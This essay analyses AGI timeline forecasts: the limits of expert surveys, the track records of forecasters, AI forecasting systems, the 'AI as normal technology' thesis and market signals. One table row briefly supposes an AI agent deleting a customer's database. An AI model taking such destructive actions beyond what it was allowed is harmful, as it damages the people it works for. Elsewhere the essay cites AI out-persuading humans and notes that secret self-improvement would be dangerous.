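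The size of a survey protects against luck, but not against errors that respondents share. They read the same news and the same papers, and many will have seen the results of earlier surveys. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* respondents are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 2,778 researchers are worth ten. Quadrupling the number of respondents would add almost nothing.

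The surveys are strong evidence about what experts believe. A quarter of the researchers in Adamczewski's combined analysis gave at least a 60% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave 1% or less. It is therefore wrong to say either that experts agree AGI is near or that serious researchers dismiss the idea.

Surveys and expert panels are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 40% chance, then learns that LEAP's median in the spring of 2026 was 2045 or later. She thinks a median that late was 90% likely if AGI won't arrive by 2032. She thinks it was still 60% likely if AGI will arrive by then, because researchers' dates barely moved between 2016 and 2022. The likelihood ratio is 60/90, or 0.67, so her probability should fall to 31%. If she had already lowered her forecast because most of the researchers she knows expect a long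 wait, she should lower it by less.

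## How accurate AI forecasters have been

How far to trust someone's date for AGI depends partly on how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but since 2022 several groups have forecast AI progress one to three years ahead, and many of those questions now have answers. Most of the forecasters underestimated progress, though they overestimated it on some questions.

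### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The organisers also wanted to learn whether people who do well on near-term questions share a view of long-term risk.

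By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
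| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. One wave of better language models caused all four, so together they favour the experts' view of AI by a ratio of perhaps 3 or 4, rather than the 65 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

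Even that result may overstate the experts' skill. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where a lot occurred.

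Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but there was no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

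### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 of them where AI would stand at the end of the year. These are the mostly early-career forecasters with short timelines described in the previous section. They could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened.

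| Question | Starting value, including o3 | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
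| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was close to the actual result on most benchmarks. It was too low on Cybench, where some participants hadn't looked at the trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

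Forecasters were least accurate on revenue. Part of the error came from starting with OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the total at the end of that year, which was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the same growth to the right figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion and closed around 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

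They were also too relaxed about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of this risk from medium to high, and it did. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but they underestimated the possibility that a model could also meet OpenAI's criteria by giving enough help to people with basic training.

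### Todd's scorecard

Todd did the most recent scoring, in October 2026. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with other people's.

| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
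| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Not stated; 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro result depends on which problems are used, but even the 33% that the Forecasting Research Institute reported for GPT-5.2 is higher than these forecasts for a year later.

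Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has had none. So someone can badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about its economic effects, at least for a year or two.

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. He says AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. As a rule of thumb, he says, what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

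This is useful evidence, but Todd scored his own work and chose which questions to include. His scorecard appeared just after a run of impressive results in mathematics, which made forecasts of slow progress look especially bad. The ranking of company leaders is the least reliable part, because they rarely attach probabilities or exact criteria to their predictions, and someone who picked different quotations could rank them differently.

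Todd also considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, although it predicted progress that was too fast, while most forecasts predicted progress that was too slow. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them, so a year of events in the scenario would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion predicted for the largest AI company. Public concern about AI lagged furthest behind the scenario, and the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026.

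Lifland and Kokotajlo are also grading their own predictions, and the result depends on the method. In their first grading, in February, they got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions.

### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters can err by extrapolating the wrong trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Todd says he often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Over two years, time horizons would grow 11-fold if they doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, and 64-fold if they doubled every four, as in the new one. The halfway forecast, counting in doublings, is 26-fold, which is too high if the old trend resumes and too low if the new one continues.

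Hedging like this was reasonable, since new trends often fade. But when two trends are plausible, it is better to give an interval wide enough to include both. The misses in Todd's table are also far from independent, because once AI stayed on the fast trend, anyone who had expected the slow one would be wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons.

**Misread benchmark curves.** Todd admits he had partly judged benchmark gains by percentage points, which understates progress from a low score. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. Adding percentage points at that rate gives 70% by September 2026, while multiplying the odds at the same rate gives 90%, close to the actual 94%.

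The better method still needs a good starting point. OpenAI reported 24% for o3 within a month of the benchmark's release, and a forecaster who started from that score would have forecast only 55%. Large jumps in scores generally make forecasting harder. Epoch AI found that before o3's score came out, the median forecast for FrontierMath was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was slightly above.

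**Narrow intervals.** People are often too sure of their forecasts, as the AI Digest's participants were about revenue. Only 58% of their 80% intervals for revenue contained the result. On the five benchmarks, the average was 81%, almost exactly the intended 80%. They seem to have judged their uncertainty better for test scores, which they had followed for years, than for sales. For three of Todd's five LEAP forecasts, the result fell within his interval.

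The superforecasters of 2022 were overconfident in a more serious way. They gave less than a 10% chance to three of the four AI results in the tournament's table. Bad luck would explain one such surprise, but three are hard to excuse even if they had the same cause, because a forecaster who thought that cause more likely would have given all three results a higher chance.

### Forecasts that expected too much

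In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) points out that Musk now expects AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Todd's rule for company leaders is of little help with forecasts like these. Even if it worked for longer periods, it would turn Musk's original 20 months into anything from 20 months to five years.

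Enthusiasts also made wrong predictions on questions with exact answers. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's staff ranked high in the AI Digest survey, but Kokotajlo did worst on the RE-Bench question, where his forecast was too high.

A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. He later checked a sceptic's predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, where he notes that Zitron described Meta as a dying company in November 2024.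 Meta's revenue rose 22% the next year.

### Does a good record carry over to AGI dates?

So far, accurate forecasters don't seem to have shorter AGI timelines than inaccurate ones. If they did, that would be a reason to shorten one's own. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The 2022 tournament showed no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk.

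One reason is that some people with long timelines think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards AGI. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued AGI is decades away. Revenue and use at work are better tests of his view than benchmark scores. So far revenue has grown faster than even people with short timelines expected, which counts somewhat against the view that AI is getting better at tests but not much more useful.

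The tournament also set a more direct test by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, it will be 99 to 91 in the superforecasters' favour, which is almost no evidence, because both groups thought it unlikely that he would.

### Should forecasters just move their dates earlier?

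Even if forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, their past errors don't establish a fixed amount by which to correct every AGI date. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it had nearly reached that score more than three years early, in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. LEAP's experts put AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Todd's error could be used to move that date three years earlier, to 2047, or to cut the remaining 24 years to a quarter, which gives 2032.

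A fixed shift also assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake. Todd says he had corrected his two main errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. Moving his newer forecasts earlier would correct the same errors twice. Moving the AI Futures Project's forecast earlier would have changed it in the wrong direction. In 2025 its model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland chose 2030 instead, to allow for mistakes in the model, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

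Correcting the causes of the errors makes more sense. A forecaster can check whether an old date relied on the slower trend, percentage points or out-of-date figures, and recalculate it if so. When she can't tell how someone reached a date, as with most survey answers, she can reasonably move it modestly earlier if the same people have recently underestimated progress on related questions. She should also widen the range around it, because errors in AI forecasts have been large in both directions.

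### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark's questions come from economic and other data series, prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

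The human side of that comparison was out of date, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark also left out the discussion and updating that make superforecasters good. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are fair. AI systems may also rely on market prices they are shown. *The copier line* discusses one model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, so it may have been adjusting those prices slightly rather than making its own forecasts.

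Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having professionals and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system. These results suggest that the best AI forecasters are now about level with top humans on ordinary questions, after being clearly worse 18 months ago.

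Good general accuracy doesn't make AI forecasters reliable about AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best humans and the best AI systems have both underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Matching superforecasters is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can forecast AI progress well. Forecasters who are accurate overall can also be inaccurate on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowds of forecasters were mostly well calibrated but showed a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

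AGI questions also differ from the ones in these contests. Good Judgment's earlier article *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that the questions with answers so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. The question of when AGI will arrive is long-term and has little data behind it. Many AGI forecasts also depend on a condition, such as nobody deliberately slowing AI down, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. An AI that searches the web for evidence about AGI will also find the same surveys and timelines that people read, so its forecast may partly repeat them.

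Arguably, AI could eventually become very good at forecasting AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that a question about AGI, unlike one about a sports match, may involve little pure chance, so someone who understood the technology and the economy well enough might know almost everything about the answer. If so, better reasoning should help more with AGI than with most questions. But nobody has shown that today's systems have that understanding, and a high score on questions about exchange rates and elections wouldn't show it. Better evidence would be a set of dated forecasts about AI itself, including its time horizons, revenue and use at work, in which AI systems did better than simply extending the trend.

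## Treating AI as an ordinary commercial technology

Many forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were still right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who had never thought about AGI could have made the economic forecast by studying AI like any other new product, asking who buys it, what they use it for and how quickly they change the way they work.

### What the analyst measures

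An analyst of an ordinary technology starts with demand. She estimates how many customers have the problem the product solves, what they pay to solve it now, and how much more they would buy at a lower price. If halving the price makes customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by half.

Next she fits an adoption curve, which is usually S-shaped. In the simplest version, the odds that a customer has adopted the product grow by a constant factor each year. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports Census Bureau figures that a quarter of US businesses use AI, or odds of 1 to 3. If those odds double every two years, the share will be 40% in 2028, 57% in 2030 and 73% in 2032.

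She also measures how much people use the product, because many customers rarely use what they have adopted. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Researchers estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used it.

Prices and profits show whether the business can last. Falling prices suggest that costs are coming down if profits are rising, but a price war if losses are growing. Regulators mostly respond to harms that have already happened. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast.

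These methods work well for products that people can already try, but they help much less with a system nobody has built, because customers cannot say what they would pay for it or how they would use it.

### From methods to new ways of working

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this approach into a theory of AI's future in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They described what they thought was the median outcome but gave no probabilities.

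They separate four stages. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take full advantage of them. In software, the language model came first, then the coding agent, then the habits of programmers who supervise agents. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the fourth stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in software.

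Each stage has its own limits on speed:

- **Products need safe practice.** AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practising, but this took more than two decades because companies could only slowly expand the conditions in which it was safe to drive.
- **Errors are costly and hard to foresee.** A tool for predicting sepsis, from the health-records company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.
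- **Much knowledge is unwritten.** Employees know things about their customers and colleagues that no model can read, and companies may not want to share them.
- **Organisations have to change.** Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric one. They gained a lot once they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which took about 40 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

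Because the limits come after the improvement in methods, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however fast capabilities advance. They wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough should make anyone more or less sympathetic to their view. In Bayesian terms, they think most news about capabilities has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how AI is used can test most of their theory.

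Critics doubt that the old limits will hold. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the theses, including slow diffusion and speed limits on AI progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as earlier technologies. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems and can train the staff, whereas electricity couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory. This is a good reason to expect faster diffusion than in the past, but a weaker one where the obstacle is a law or a need for agreement among many organisations. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology for reasons other than a lack of engineering skill.

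### Their view of superintelligence

Forecasters who expect AGI soon often expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence is incoherent as people usually describe it. They argue that the important property is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of their power from knowledge and tools. A modern person would seem superintelligent to a distant ancestor with much the same brain. Since AI is also a tool, AI acting alone should be compared with people using AI.

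Narayanan and Kapoor add that people already perform close to the best possible level at many tasks, because chance limits how much better anyone could do. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so they are unlikely to be as good at it as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim was about trained teams with good tools and data, not human biology.

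Recent results challenge both predictions. The best AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions, though they haven't clearly surpassed them. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that donations are a poor test of persuasion, since people often give willingly. But the result still suggests that skilled humans were further from the limit of persuasion than the theory implies.

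As of 2026, Narayanan is more open to surprise and defends the theory "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously and thinks companies could achieve it in the laboratory. However, he treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which guarantees another. For example, an AI that designed its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years, before it could cure a disease.

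In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will measure both progress towards self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's wider effects. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so anyone who cites them to support the view that AI progress is about to stall has misunderstood them.

### Common ground with *AI 2027*

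In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor, three *AI 2027* authors and Nicholas Carlini. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop where people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

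They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything those people do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. People who lose one task to a machine can usually switch to another, but strong AGI would by definition also be better at switching to the new task.

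theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, concludes that the whole dispute is about whether AI can learn to do everything a human can. That isn't quite right, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They doubt that anyone can get there inside a laboratory. In their view, building strong AGI takes repeated feedback from the real world, which limits its speed. The *AI 2027* authors think that automating AI research could be enough.

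Some of the shared predictions now look too conservative. All six authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Less than a year later, OpenAI's model was solving open problems in mathematics, mostly from a single prompt. People chose the problems, and mathematics needs no laboratory, but this is much closer to independent discovery than either side expected so soon. The *AI 2027* team has also moved its dates much earlier, so the two camps probably disagree more about the next two years than they did when they wrote the essay.

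### One capability gain, two readings

Suppose a new model can finish software tasks that take a person a week. An analyst who treats AI as an ordinary commercial technology will ask how this will affect sales and work, while an AGI forecaster will ask what it implies about future systems.

| Development | The ordinary analyst asks | The AGI forecaster asks |
|---|---|---|
| AI finishes week-long software tasks | Who will pay for this, and how much of their work is coding? | How many more doublings until AI can replace a company's whole coding staff? |
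| AI proves a famous theorem | Which products does this make cheaper or better? | Would a narrow AI have managed it? |
| An agent deletes a customer's database | How much will checking and insurance slow adoption? | Do newer models make fewer such mistakes? |

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Narayanan estimates that building is perhaps a third of the work. If AI made building instant and left the rest unchanged, a team could produce only 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much.

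The data they cite fit this account fairly well. Among 100,000 developers, AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. If writing code had been about 26% of the work and agents made it eight times faster, we would expect a 30% gain in output. This is only a rough check, because lines of code are a poor measure of speed and releases vary in size, but it shows how a large gain in one ability can produce a modest gain in output.

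The AGI forecaster can accept all of this and still object that the other two parts are also cognitive work, which a later model might learn to do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a decision for everyone, that decision stops giving any company an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. They also reply that society can choose to keep people accountable. The second reply is stronger. If AI became better than people at the harder decisions too, a company that kept people in charge would do so because of law, trust or principle.

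### What the economic data show

Productivity statistics look ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) reports that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. That share can stay the same while gains grow at companies that already benefit, but it provides no evidence that the benefits are spreading to more companies.

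The labor market looks ordinary too. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The AI figure may be too high, because Narayanan and Kapoor found that the companies in several well-known cases had been under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation or AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one company had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may have reasons not to tick the box, so the true number could be higher.

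AI is more likely to reduce hiring than to cause layoffs. Federal Reserve economists estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. An analyst who counted only layoffs would miss this effect.

One explanation for the slow spread is that agents are unreliable. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company can then safely give it. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, so someone has to check all its work. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score.

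These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion, but they are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. *AI 2027* also predicted gradual diffusion until strong AGI existed. If ordinary productivity growth in 2026 was 95% likely without AGI by 2030 and 90% likely with it, seeing that growth should lower a 40% forecast of AGI by 2030 only to 39%.

AI companies' sales are harder to call ordinary. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic's sales had reached $100 billion by July 2026, which implies that they had doubled about every four months since the end of 2025. Customers wouldn't pay so much so soon for systems that were good only at tests, although some of them may be experimenting or afraid of being left behind.

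Yet $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the US economy, so sales can grow this fast while productivity figures stay unremarkable. If sales kept doubling every four months, they would match the whole US economy in under three years. Growth must therefore slow soon unless AI transforms the economy first. The slowdown may have already begun, as the title of Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) suggests.

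**Investment.** Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). These plans show that their managers expect huge demand for computing. But investors also spent heavily on railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, which were ordinary technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and many lost money. A data center can also pay for itself without AGI. The boom matters more as a cause of further AI progress than as evidence of how far that progress will go.

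### Where adoption is fast

Diffusion has taken months inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. By comparison, 16% of US employees used AI daily in the third quarter, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).

Few of the usual limits on adoption apply inside AI companies. The staff know the tools, much of the work is software, a failed experiment rarely hurts a customer, and no regulator has to approve each use. The company can also reorganise itself around its own product. AI research is the one industry where fast adoption could produce much more capable AI, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is the evidence that most challenges the view of AI as an ordinary commercial technology.

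Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that faster research doesn't remove the limits outside the lab. As *Lab vs. Life* explains, they expect progress to come from a back-and-forth between research and real-world use, while in *AI 2027* superintelligence develops in relative isolation. Their answer is persuasive about when AI will transform medicine or law, but less useful for predicting when an AI company will have a system that meets one of the definitions of AGI.

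It also doesn't settle how dangerous that system would be. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But a company can use a system for its own research before selling it to anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in the joint essay that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also concede, in a footnote to their 2025 guide, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By their own standard, a forecaster who believes METR should put somewhat less weight on the ordinary view than before.

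### Why share prices say little about AGI

The value of AI companies may be a poor guide to the probability of AGI, even though investors have money at stake. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 19, 2026, and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the stock's first close, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

Suppose Anthropic would be worth $1 trillion if AI stays an ordinary technology and $10 trillion if AGI arrives. A price of $1.75 trillion then implies an 8% chance of AGI. If the company would be worth $1.5 trillion without AGI, the same price implies 3%. If it would be worth $1 trillion without AGI, but competition or taxes would limit its value with AGI to $4 trillion, the price implies 25%. Nobody knows these values, so the price is compatible with very different probabilities of AGI.

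A share price also leaves out much of what AGI could do. Another company might build it first, a government might take control of it, or it might kill the shareholders. A high probability of AGI would not make the shares more valuable in any of these cases. The price also moves for reasons other than the chance of AGI. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above $83 by December 4, though the chance of AGI surely didn't change that much.

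### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates avoid some of these problems. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting AGI should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people expect it to go well or badly. Someone who expects to be either far richer or dead in 20 years has less reason to save now. If many people save less and borrow more, rates rise.

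A standard formula in economics expresses this:

*r* = *ρ* + *m* + *γg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, no risk of extinction and a *γ* of 1, the rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate is 11%. If growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction rises to 5%, the rate is 8%.

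When they wrote, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%. They also showed that countries with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates, as the formula predicts. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting on higher rates.

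The argument is much stronger against a confident forecast than against a moderate one. At a rate of 3%, a promise of $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today. Suppose there is a 20% chance that by then the money will be worthless to its owner, because everyone is either dead or immensely rich. The promise is then worth $33 today, which raises the rate to only 3.8%. A 50% chance would raise it to 5.4%. Over a shorter period the effect is larger, and a 20% chance within ten years would raise a ten-year rate from 3% to 5.3%. Low rates are therefore hard to reconcile with investors who expect AGI to transform everything within a decade, but a 20% chance over 30 years would be hard to detect in the rate on a long bond.

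Several objections apply even to the strong case:

- **The bet is unattractive.** Someone who expects extinction gains little from winning it, and may have to wait years for other traders to agree.
- **People might save more.** Workers who expect AGI to destroy their wages have a reason to buy assets now, which would push rates down.
- **Rates have many other causes.** Government borrowing raises them, and so does a boom in building data centers, even if AI stays ordinary.
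- **Traders may not know.** Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose about tenfold in the three years after the argument appeared, so the market of early 2023 had badly underestimated even the commercial demand for AI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, provides a more direct test by examining US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula above, this implies that traders came to expect either less growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. The sample of releases is small, but the results do not support the idea that bond traders were preparing for AGI.

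Interest rates are best treated as a survey of investors. They show that most investors don't expect transformative AI soon, and a forecaster who does should be able to explain what she knows that they don't. Many of them have probably never considered the question, so a brief explanation may be enough.

### What would separate the two views by the end of 2028

According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025–26 would significantly change his view. That period is nearly over, and on the whole his condition doesn't seem to have been met. Coding agents arguably meet the standard for programmers, but when Epoch AI recently tested models on its own office work, none performed as well as an employee should.

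The next two years offer better tests. The entries below are approximate readings of each view, since neither side has signed up to them.

| Measure | If AI remains a normal technology | If strong AGI is close |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents' papers on open-ended research questions | Expert reviewers still reject nearly all of them | Reviewers accept many |
| Reliability of general-purpose agents | Rises slowly, with most gains in products built for one job | Catches up with accuracy |
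| Software releases per developer | At most about 50% above the level before agents | Several times that level |
| Geopolitical forecasting | AI stays about level with trained human teams | AI is clearly ahead |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Growth slows sharply as existing budgets run out | Keeps multiplying as AI takes over whole jobs |

The first test is the most useful. Reviewers rejected the first papers, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. Suppose someone gives each view a 50% chance, and thinks the chance that reviewers will accept many papers by the end of 2028 is 60% if strong AGI is close and 10% if it isn't. Acceptance would raise their probability of strong AGI being close from 50% to 86%, and continued rejection would lower it to 31%.

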